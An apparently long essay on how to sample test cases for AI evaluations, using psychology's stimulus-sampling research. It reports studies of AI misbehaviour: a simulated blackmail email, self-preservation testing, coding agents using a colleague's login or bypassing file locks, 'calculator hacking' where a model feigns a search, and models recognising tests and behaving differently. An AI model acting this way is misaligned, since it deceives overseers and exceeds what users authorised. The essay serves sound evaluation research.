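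One blackmail email in a simulation shows that we can't assume the chance of a real incident is zero, which is a good argument for cheap precautions. Suppose an incident would cost a company £5 million, and having an employee approve the model's emails would prevent it. If approval costs £100 a year, it's worth paying for as long as the chance of an incident is above 0.002% a year. If it costs £1 million a year, the chance would have to be above 20%. The simulated email may be enough to justify spending £100, but to justify spending £1 million the company would need evidence of how often such incidents happen.

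Summerfield and colleagues consider a stronger reply, that scheming could be so catastrophic that we should accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They answer that letting the stakes affect how we assess evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right, but we can take precautions against something without convincing ourselves that it's likely, as people do when they buy smoke alarms.

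They also argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is much less worrying, because we can tell a compliant model what to do. That helps only if the person giving the instructions has good intentions, and the founder who was hiding a payment did not.

### Rewording tests of misalignment

Rewording a scenario can help check whether its result is misleading. In 2026 a small team spent five days doing this with three tests, which measured models' honesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (how far they told users what they wanted to hear). The team tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models, from adding typos to changing the tone, and repeated the original prompts 20 times for comparison.

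The effects of rewording a prompt differed between models and didn't carry over from one test to another. More capable models weren't clearly less sensitive to rewording, and larger changes didn't clearly have larger effects. A model could look badly misaligned on the honesty test but not on the sycophancy test. The main exception was that models were consistently more sycophantic when the prompt presented a situation as hypothetical. But this was one of 78 combinations of rewording and test, so it could be due to chance.

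Rewording seemed to matter, most clearly on the sycophancy test, where it changed almost all the models' scores by more than repeating the same prompt did. The team started from only seven prompts and ran each reworded version only four times, so it is unclear whether rewording has no consistent effect on misalignment or the experiment was too small to find one.

### Tools that generate scenarios

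Writing a detailed scenario by hand takes a long time, so researchers now have AI models do most of the writing. In Anthropic's tool Petri, a person writes a short seed instruction describing a situation. An AI model called the auditor makes up the details and plays everyone the tested model deals with, and another model scores the conversation. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 seed instructions. Anthropic ran each tested model on all of them twice, with a different auditor each time, which produced 362 conversations per model.

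Using 181 seeds is better than relying on one story about an affair, but the average score still depends on which seeds people wrote. Suppose 20 of the seeds give a model a chance to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them. Its deception rate across all the seeds is about 5.5%. Adding 20 more seeds of the same kind would raise the rate to about 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the mix of seeds is "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

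A seed can also fail to produce the intended situation. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, opportunities to misbehave came up later and among more mundane details. Some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed or ignored these opportunities. A low score could therefore mean either that a model chose not to misbehave or that it didn't notice the opportunity.

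Petri is meant for exploring, while another Anthropic tool measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain how it works:

1. A researcher describes a behaviour and can add example conversations.
2. A model studies the description and works out what to measure.
3. It writes many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
4. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test.
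5. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for self-preservation, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model. However, they gave Bloom a transcript from the blackmail study as its example, so the new scenarios may share some of that study's features. The number of scenarios can also be misleading, because at one setting a set of 50 consists of ten different ideas plus four variations on each, which is more like ten test cases than fifty.

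Which model writes the scenarios also matters. When Gupta and colleagues asked for prompts to test political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning prompts than any other model. In a test of whether four Claude models favoured themselves when acting as judges, their ranking by bias changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluating model did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting tested. That finding deserves more confidence than the order of the other three because it doesn't depend on a single test design.

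Later researchers have tried to make the scenarios depend less on their authors' wording and imagination. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removes 32 unsuitable seeds from Petri's 181 and samples 50 at random from the remaining 149. Its tests of coding agents use 12 selected seeds and a reworded version of each. Random sampling helps the results generalise to all 149 seeds, but not to situations that nobody wrote a seed for.

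Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from real conversations instead. They took 100 sessions in which programmers had worked with an AI coding agent, cut each one off partway, and had an auditor continue it towards a chosen temptation. They were looking for overeagerness, meaning going beyond what the user has authorised. They used the same 100 sessions to test three models with three temptations, for a total of 900 tests.

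The agent's misconduct varied more with the temptation than with the model. Depending on the model, the agent used a colleague's login details in 1% to 6% of sessions, changed files when the user had only asked questions in 6% to 31%, and got around a lock on a file in 87% to 94%. A different model had the highest rate for each temptation, so Lim and Neo could have made any of the three models look the most overeager by testing only one temptation. They also had to decide what counted as misconduct. A person who checked ten verdicts about the sessions with questions disagreed with three, because the agent had edited only comments or documents, not working code.

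The high figures for the locked file are hard to interpret, because an agent might reasonably take the lock for a fault that needs fixing. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the test with a written rule that read-only files must not be changed. Without the rule, all three models had bypassed the lock at similarly high rates. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of the 100 sessions.

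## Sampling many cases: the statistics

Lim and Neo could have tested each temptation by running one programming session 100 times, which would have been easier than collecting 100 sessions. But they would have learned a lot about that session and very little about any other. We can calculate how much better it is to use 100 sessions from the run-to-run variance and the between-case variance.

### One case a hundred times, or a hundred cases once

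Suppose the accountant wants to know what share of her clients' tax questions a model gets right. She picks questions at random and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. We can split each score into parts:

score = overall mean + case effect + run error

The overall mean is the model's average over all her clients' questions, which is the number she wants. The case effect is how much better or worse the model does on this question than on average, and it stays the same however often she repeats the question. The run error is whatever changes from one run to the next.

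If she tries m questions, runs each one n times and averages the scores, the variance of her average is

σ²(case)/m + σ²(run)/(mn)

Here σ(case) and σ(run) are the standard deviations of the case effects and the run errors, which measure how much each typically varies. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far her average is likely to be from the overall mean.

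Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3, which would fit a model that gets about 76% of the questions right. This table shows three ways she could use 100 runs.

| Questions (m) | Runs of each (n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

With one question, the case effect contributes 0.09 to the variance and the run error 0.0009. Even a million runs would leave the standard error at 0.30, because repeating a question doesn't make it more typical. With 100 questions, her estimate would probably be within about eight percentage points of the model's true accuracy.

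For a fixed number of runs, new questions are always at least as good as repeats, but repeats become worthwhile when new questions are expensive. If a question costs £10 to write and check and 10p to run, £1,000 pays for 99 questions run once, with a standard error of 0.043, or 90 questions run ten times each, with a standard error of 0.033. The best number of runs per question is σ(run)/σ(case) × √(cost of a question / cost of a run), which is ten here. Repeats would add much less for a model as consistent as GPT-6.2 Astra was on Humanity's First Exam.

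### From words to witnesses

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested chatbots. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. We can use the usual statistical test to judge whether another 50 people would probably do the same with these words, but not whether the difference would hold for another 20 nouns and 20 verbs.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers were treating people as a random factor, a sample from a larger population, but words as a fixed factor, as if no other words mattered. They then drew conclusions about language in general. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) credits Coleman (1964) with an earlier version of the argument but says that Clark's was more influential.

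Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, made a similar argument about experiments that use people as stimuli. If participants treat a male experimenter differently from a female one, the reason may be gender or any other difference between those two individuals. Wells and Windschitl say such an experiment has a sample size of one, no matter how many participants it has.

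They illustrate this with research on whether jurors believe children. Several researchers had filmed a child and an adult giving the same scripted testimony. People found the adult more credible in some studies, the child in others, and neither in the rest. In 1989, Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, and had seven people rate each one. Credibility varied far more within the age groups than between them. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, which explains why the earlier studies disagreed.

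Using one witness from each group can even reverse a real difference. Wells and Windschitl imagine that adults are more credible on average but that the two groups overlap by half. If researchers picked one child and one adult at random, there would be a 10.7% chance that the child was more credible. Adding participants would make this misleading result more likely to reach statistical significance. Two witnesses from each group are better than one, but still not enough. If the groups did not differ in credibility, there would be a one in three chance that both children were more credible than both adults, or the other way round.

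Psychologists can easily miss this problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists and students a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 people for directions. People helped the man 88% of the time and the woman 57% of the time, and the researcher concluded that gender made the difference. Only 8% of the academic staff who read this version objected that the study had used just one man and one woman. Another version named the pair Frank Miller and Judy Tendore, and 63% of the staff who read it objected. Only 48 staff members replied in total, but the difference is large. Naming the two people seems to make it easier to notice that they may not be typical of their genders.

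### Why more participants are not enough

Even researchers who saw the problem had trouble dealing with it, because the standard methods were awkward when both people and stimuli were random factors. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny, recommended mixed models, which estimate the variance from people and the variance from stimuli at the same time.

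Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that extra participants can't make up for too few stimuli. Suppose researchers want to detect a medium-sized difference between two categories of faces, and 30% of the variance in people's responses comes from differences between individual faces. With eight faces in total, the chance of detecting the difference is at most about 20%, even with thousands of participants. With 32 faces, it can reach about 70%.

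They suggest some ways round this. If 30 participants can each rate only 15 faces, the researchers could divide them into three groups and give each group its own 15 faces, instead of showing everyone the same 15. This triples the number of faces without any extra work for the participants. It also helps to use each stimulus in both conditions of an experiment, as philosophers do with a matched pair, because the features that the two versions share cancel out. For the same reason, an evaluator comparing two AI models should give them the same questions.

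A study with many participants can still have a small sample of stimuli. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticised an experiment in which more than 250,000 people received emails. Recipients were less likely to answer when the sender's name suggested a Black person, but the experiment used only ten names. The original paper repeated its analysis leaving out one name at a time. This is a good way to check whether a single name produced the whole result, but Mitterer recommends a mixed model, which estimates how much the result might change with ten new names.

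In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni extended the criticism to tasks and research sites. He argued that psychologists routinely generalise across tasks and sites without treating them as samples, and then draw sweeping conclusions that their statistics don't support. One of his examples was verbal overshadowing, in which witnesses who describe a criminal's face become worse at recognising it. Many studies of this effect, including a large multi-laboratory replication, had used the original materials. The replication provided good evidence about those materials but little about other crimes and faces.

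In this case the effect did carry over to new materials. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* reports that both age groups picked the culprit out of a lineup less often if they had described him first. Yarkoni's criticism was still fair, because nobody could have known this from the replication.

### The risky shift

Sometimes the result doesn't carry over to other cases. In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that people made riskier decisions after discussing them in a group than they had alone. Many people would have expected a committee to be more cautious than its members, and this "risky shift" became a popular research topic.

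Most of this research used the same 12 stories. UBC Sauder's *Choice Dilemmas Questionnaire (CDQ)* gives the example of Mr B, who has a severe heart ailment. He can change many of his strongest habits or have an operation that might either cure or kill him. Participants imagine advising Mr B and give the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the operation. They do this alone, then discuss the story and decide as a group.

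*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a 2015 paper by Westfall, Judd and Kenny, describes how almost the entire literature depended on this one set of stories, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. In most of the stories, people already leaned towards the risky option before they talked. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean, so groups became more cautious when psychologists gave them stories in which people leaned towards caution. Psychologists now call this effect group polarisation.

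The original results were correct for the 12 stories, and repeating the experiments with new participants would have kept confirming them. Westfall, Judd and Kenny therefore recommend that a replication use new stimuli as well as new people, and often more stimuli than the original.

### Benchmark and generalized accuracy in NIST's report

The two kinds of accuracy in the NIST report by Keller and colleagues also differ in whether the questions are a fixed or a random factor. Benchmark accuracy treats them as fixed. If the accountant cared only about the 100 questions in her test, the case effects would be part of what she wanted to measure. Only differences between runs would cause error, so the variance would be σ²(run)/(mn). Generalized accuracy treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so the variance also includes σ²(case)/m.

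Suppose she runs each of the 100 questions ten times, and both standard deviations are still 0.3. Her 95% margin of error is about two percentage points for benchmark accuracy and six for generalized accuracy. Running each question more times would shrink the first margin towards zero but would hardly change the second.

Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation includes differences between questions, which don't cause error in benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed.

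Keller and colleagues compared several statistical methods using results from 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They recommend generalized linear mixed models, which can handle right-or-wrong answers. Like PromptEval, this method estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave much the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods, but with narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, such as how question difficulty varies, that evaluators can only partly check.

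Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had particularly high difficulty estimates for the 22 models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen. Perhaps different questions are hard for people and for models, or perhaps the labels are wrong even for people. Either way, a user who tests a model on a few questions that look hard to her may be choosing questions that are easy for the model.

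Few AI researchers do calculations like these. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is one of the exceptions. It uses mixed models to study, for example, how web search affects a model's answers, and it allows for some prompts being harder than others. Web search probably also helps more with some prompts than with others, but the analysis the paper describes doesn't allow for this. Leaving out such differences can make an average effect look more certain than it is, and Judd and colleagues generally recommend including them.

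### Generalizability theory

Results can also depend on things other than cases and runs, such as who does the marking. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s to deal with this in educational and psychological testing. A student's exam mark may depend on the choice of questions, the examiner and the day. In the theory, these sources of variation are called facets. Researchers first run a study to estimate how much variance comes from each facet, then use the estimates to plan the real test. If examiners disagree a lot, for example, it may be better to add a second examiner than more questions. In an AI evaluation, the facets might be cases, runs and AI judges.

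The theory also provides a measure of how far we can trust a comparison. Suppose we want to rank several models, and their true averages have a standard deviation of 0.05. Each model is also unusually good or bad at particular cases, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the run errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from true differences between them:

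coefficient = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.2²/m + 0.3²/(mn))

If each model gets ten cases with ten runs of each, the coefficient is 0.34, so about two thirds of the variation in their scores is noise. With 100 cases and one run of each, the coefficient is 0.66. The formula leaves out how hard a case is for *all* the models, because every model gets the same cases.

### When no test fails

The bank that wants its model never to leak a password needs a different calculation, because it hopes to see no failures. Suppose the model leaks a password in a share p of conversations. The chance that n randomly drawn conversations include no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can work out how high p would have to be for this chance to fall to 5%:

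(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this limit, the chance of seeing no leaks would have been less than 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Randomly drawn cases, with no failures | Exact limit on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
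| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

With one case, 3/n would be 300%, so we have to use the exact formula, which shows that after a single success the model could still fail on almost 95% of cases. Even 300 successes may not be very reassuring. If the bank's model has 10,000 conversations a day, a leak rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 leaks a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the bank would need about three million tests without a leak.

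The number n counts independent draws from the target population. If the bank runs one prompt 300 times without a leak, the leak rate on that prompt is probably below 1%, but the bank has still tried only one case. Slight variations on a case may not add much either. If the variations in one of Bloom's sets of 50 scenarios always turned out the same way as the ten originals, n would effectively be ten, and the limit after no failures would be 26% instead of 6%.

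### When nobody drew the cases at random

All these formulas assume that the cases are a random sample from the target population. That assumption is usually false, because researchers write the cases themselves or pick ones that seem interesting.

Wells and Windschitl reply that researchers can treat stimuli as a random factor without having sampled them randomly, and they cite Kenny's observation that experimenters rarely sample participants randomly either. They are right that the calculation is still worth doing, because it helps us judge whether the result would hold for more cases of the same kind, such as a second batch by the same authors. If it probably wouldn't, there is no point in arguing about whether it holds for a wider population.

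But a good result from this calculation doesn't justify a conclusion about a wider population. Suppose ten of the 12 risky-shift stories had produced a shift towards risk. If stories in general were equally likely to produce a shift in either direction, a result at least this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. A test that treated the stories as a random sample would have supported the claim that groups usually become riskier, but they weren't a random sample, because most of them made people lean towards risk in the first place.

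A larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative cases. Suppose the accountant writes her own questions, and the model scores ten percentage points lower on them because they are harder than her clients' questions. With 100 questions, her typical error is about 11 points. With 10,000, it is still about ten, although the standard error has fallen below half a point and makes the result look precise. For hand-written cases, the standard error is best treated as a minimum for the likely error.

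The comparison with participants is also a little too generous to test cases. Psychology students may be unusual, but they aren't chosen to produce a certain result, whereas researchers write vignettes with a hypothesis in mind, and SaliTrap kept the prompts that models failed. It therefore helps to have several people write the cases independently, as Landy's research teams did.

### A few cases chosen to rule out confounds

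Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis think the whole approach has the wrong goal. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), they argue that psychologists usually choose stimuli unsystematically and then average over them, which makes confounds likely to arise and unlikely to be noticed. Simonsohn says the main reason to use several stimuli is to make sure that an effect has the cause we think it has. This is internal validity, whereas earlier writers on the statistics of stimuli mostly worried about external validity. If he is right, five to ten stimuli can be more than enough in many situations, and it matters more how researchers choose them and whether the results are consistent than how many there are or what the average is.

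One of his examples is a study of when it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret. Participants read vignettes about secret acts, drawn from 20 pairs in which the act was intentional in one version and unintentional in the other. The researchers reported only the averages, which supported their hypothesis that revealing a secret is more acceptable if the act was intentional. When Simonsohn and his colleagues plotted each pair separately, the effect was significant in 11 of the 20.

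The largest effect came from a story about John, who had cut himself either on purpose, because of emotional pain, or by accident while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal John's self-harm to get him help rather than to punish him. In the pair with the smallest effect, Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets, which isn't a misdeed. Researchers would not have thought of these explanations from the averages alone. Simonsohn admits that they are speculative, but researchers could test them with new vignettes.

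An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In another study, students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in open or closed poses. On average, they chose a Black partner 23% of the time with one pose and 22% with the other, so the researchers concluded that pose made no difference to this choice. But pose made a significant difference for about half of the Black partners. Students chose one man 47% of the time when his pose was closed and only 13% when it was open.

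Simonsohn and his colleagues propose a procedure for choosing stimuli called Mix-and-Match. It uses stratified sampling, dividing the possible stimuli into types and drawing some from each. Other researchers can then see how the stimuli were chosen and repeat the procedure.

They are right about claims that one thing causes another. If we want to know whether a model understands errands like the car wash, we would learn much more by adding a few cases about trips to buy a gift card than by adding another hundred about car washes, which would only shrink the standard error.

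A few stimuli can also reveal that an effect is inconsistent. If we picked five of the 20 pairs about secrets at random, we would have a 96% chance of getting at least one of the 11 that showed a significant effect and at least one of the nine that didn't. But we couldn't tell how common the effect was. If three of our five pairs showed it, the share among all similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

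So the larger samples that Judd and colleagues recommend are necessary for rate claims and for estimating the size of an average effect. With ten tax questions, the accountant would have a standard error of 0.13, and even ten correct answers would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations suggesting that researchers may need more than 100 stimuli to detect smaller effects. That many could tire participants, so the paper examines designs in which each person sees only some of the stimuli. AI models don't get tired, so large samples are easier to use with them.

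*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), a commentary on Yarkoni's paper, argues that however many settings we test, we can generalise only if we have a theory that explains what they have in common. This is close to Norton's point about bismuth. The accountant has no theory of which tax questions a model will get wrong, so she needs a large sample of questions.

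## Representativeness and evidence from real use

The accountant can trust a large random sample because she draws it from her own clients' questions. If she drew it from a textbook, she would learn how well the model answers textbook questions, however many she used. Egon Brunswik saw the same problem in psychology and argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about everyday life should sample situations from it, just as they sample people.

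### Brunswik's representative design

Brunswik called his method representative design. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain that a researcher using it either draws stimuli at random from the environment or creates stimuli that preserve the environment's properties. They contrast it with the usual approach, systematic design, in which an experimenter varies one or a few features and controls the rest. A philosopher's matched pair is a pure example of systematic design.

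In a 1940s study of how people judge size, Brunswik had someone interrupt a graduate student from time to time on the street, on campus and at home. Each time, she had to say which length or distance she was most aware of. Brunswik admitted, in a passage quoted by Hoffrage and Hertwig, that these situations might not perfectly represent life, but he thought they were far more varied than anything a laboratory could offer. They still all came from one student's life, and Hogarth (2005) stresses that participants as well as situations should represent the populations that researchers draw conclusions about.

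Representative design makes it hard to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together in real life, because a random sample keeps them together. This is why Kamm prefers invented cases to real ones. Systematic design can separate the features, but we can't learn from it how often the result would hold outside the experiment.

An essay from the Brunswik Society (2022) says the principle behind the method is that we may generalise only to circumstances or objects that we have sampled. This rule is too strict. Marie Curie didn't need a random sample of the world's radium chloride, because she had good reason to think it was all alike. The rule is a sensible default when we have no such reason.

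### What is there to sample?

For a claim about how well a model serves its users, the environment is the requests they send. These requests differ between users, so the accountant should sample her clients' questions even if a sample of all users' requests is easier to get.

Some moral claims are also about a population of cases. The claim that people should usually keep inconvenient promises is about the promises people actually make. We could interrupt people during the day, as Brunswik did, and ask what they had promised and to whom. We would still have to judge each case ourselves, but the cases would come from ordinary life, not only from thought experiments about deathbeds and desert islands.

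The claim that killing is in itself worse than letting die is different, because it covers every possible case. Nobody can draw a random sample of possible cases. There are infinitely many, and how many are of a certain kind depends on how we count. Rachels's bathroom could count as one case, or as a thousand that differ only in their tiles. So saying that a principle holds in 95% of possible cases makes no sense unless we first decide how much weight each case gets. A universal claim doesn't need a sample, because one clear counterexample refutes it and its support has to come from argument.

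Problems arise when someone moves from a claim about a single imagined case to a claim about a population of real ones. An example is the argument from the captured terrorist to a policy of torture, since the policy would apply to the interrogations that really happen.

### Typical, evenly spread and failure-seeking cases

Evaluators choose test cases for AI models in roughly three ways. They can take cases that are typical of use, spread cases evenly over a set of types they have defined, or look for cases that make the model fail. Suppose the accountant's clients ask three types of question:

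| Type of question | Share of clients' questions | Share the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a tax rate | 90% | 1% |
| Calculating a bill | 9% | 10% |
| Deciding whether an exemption applies | 1% | 40% |

Three different failure rates could all be correct for the same model, depending on how the questions are chosen. In a typical sample, the model would get about 2.2% of questions wrong (0.9% + 0.9% + 0.4%), and in a test with equal numbers of each type, 17%. Someone looking for failures would soon concentrate on exemptions, keep the questions that the model failed, and end up with a failure rate near 100%.

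| How the evaluator chooses cases | What the result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of use | A rate claim about current use | Failures too rare to turn up in the sample |
| Spread evenly over defined types | A rate claim about each type, and comparisons between types | Types that nobody defined, and how common each type is |
| Chosen to provoke failure | An existence claim that the model can fail in this way | How often it fails in practice |

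The even spread is useful even though its 17% overstates how often the model would fail on the clients' questions. A typical sample of 100 questions would contain only about one exemption question, too few to show that the model is bad at them. With 100 questions of each type, the accountant could estimate all three failure rates, then weight them by the clients' mix to recover the 2.2%. If exemptions later rose to 10% of the questions and lookups fell to 81%, she could calculate the new overall rate, about 5.7%, without running another test.

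Tests that look for failures, such as SaliTrap, are the right choice when a single failure would change a decision. A search that finds none is more reassuring the harder the evaluators looked.

### What people ask chatbots

To choose typical cases, we need to know what people use models for. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. AI models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, although programming features heavily in tests of AI models.

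The paper also shows how misleading an informal sample can be. Another researcher had collected online posts about how people use AI and concluded that therapy and companionship were the most common use. In the random sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. People probably post more often about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that shortened an email.

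Even a large random sample represents only the population it came from. This one left out business accounts, people who said they were under 18, and people who opted out of sharing their messages for training. It is also weak evidence about other companies' users. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, coding was the top use of Anthropic's Claude in February 2026, at 35%.

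Use also varies between countries. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and a lot of translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. OpenAI's categories are too broad to show these uses. They recruited people who do paid tasks online, two thirds of whom were men, and warn that the results don't represent whole countries.

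In their data, participants had 162 conversations on average, but the median was only 60, because some people use ChatGPT far more than others. If we draw conversations at random, we mostly get those of heavy users. To find out how well a model serves the typical *user*, we should draw a person first and then one of that person's conversations.

The population also changes. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media had become the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. A sample that was representative two years ago would now contain too few of these requests.

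A test can also cover the right topics but be worded unlike real requests. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that programmers had sent to AI coding agents with the problems in two popular benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. When the researchers cut and reworded 381 benchmark problems to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. One model moved from fourth place to second, though it had scored about the same as the models it overtook.

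Kim and colleagues tested several versions of each problem, so they could also find out what caused the drop. Casual wording made little difference. Leaving out what the program *should* do mattered much more, and including it raised success on bug fixes by eight points. The study combines Brunswik's method with a matched pair, using real requests to choose which differences to test and controlled versions to find out which of them mattered. The drop may overstate the problem in practice, because programmers can add the missing detail when an agent misunderstands them.

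### Tests made from real conversations

A developer with millions of stored conversations can use them as test cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Draw messages at random from users' recent conversations with an older model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
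4. Use AI graders to count each known type of misbehaviour and to look for new types.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The last step makes this work unusual, because most evaluators never find out whether their results held in real use. Here the test produces a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

The researchers compared these forecasts with forecasts based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases, both methods had made a prediction and a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a new release. The forecasts based on typical conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 of these cases. Those based on challenging prompts got it right in seven, which is about as good as tossing a coin. With only 13 cases the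 exact success rates are uncertain, but we should expect this result if cases chosen because they caused failures are a poor guide to how often failures happen.

The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than the baseline for 11 of 20 types, but no better overall. Among the 11 types whose rates changed a lot, the forecasts were more accurate for eight, but nobody knows before a release which types will change that much.

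OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and real use, not to the choice of conversations. They suspect these differences arose mainly because the system they used to generate replies was not the one that serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since dealt with this problem.

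Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations that old. They were much worse for misbehaviour involving tool use and long tasks, which people rarely asked of chatbots at the time. The choice of public collection may matter too. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports that 29% of the conversations in two such collections involved requests for advice, compared with 57% in a third.

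Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging dangerous scenarios, the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. So a ranking can stay nearly the same even when evaluators choose the cases in a completely different way. One possible reason is that Petri's average scores depend heavily on ordinary failures, such as making things up. Another is that newer models may do better on both tests, in which case release dates alone would explain much of the agreement.

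### When the model recognises a test

Even a perfect sample of users' requests can become unrepresentative if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model leaks a password in 1% of real conversations but never when it detects a test. An evaluator who runs 10,000 well-chosen prompts in an obviously artificial setting will see no leaks. Using the 3/n rule, the evaluator would conclude that the leak rate is below 0.03%, when it is more than 30 times higher. More prompts wouldn't help, because every test case would share a feature that real conversations lack.

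Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were obvious clues. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

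A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. They found such remarks in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations. Awareness of being tested may matter less for a maths test, since the model still has to do the maths, but it is a serious problem for tests of honesty or obedience. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of such tests.

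The mice experiment depended on the students believing that the shocks were real, and tests made from real conversations are similarly believable. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same percentage as for real use. Coding agents are harder to fool because they use files and websites. OpenAI can't run an untested model on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the systems' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original code, examples of past responses and other help, this rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. A more capable model might still be able to tell the real and simulated sessions apart.

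### Rare failures at scale

By June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. A failure that happened once in a million messages would have happened about 2,600 times a day, but a test of 10,000 typical messages would have had only a 1% chance of catching it. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that volume, such behaviour could still occur up to 13,000 times a day.

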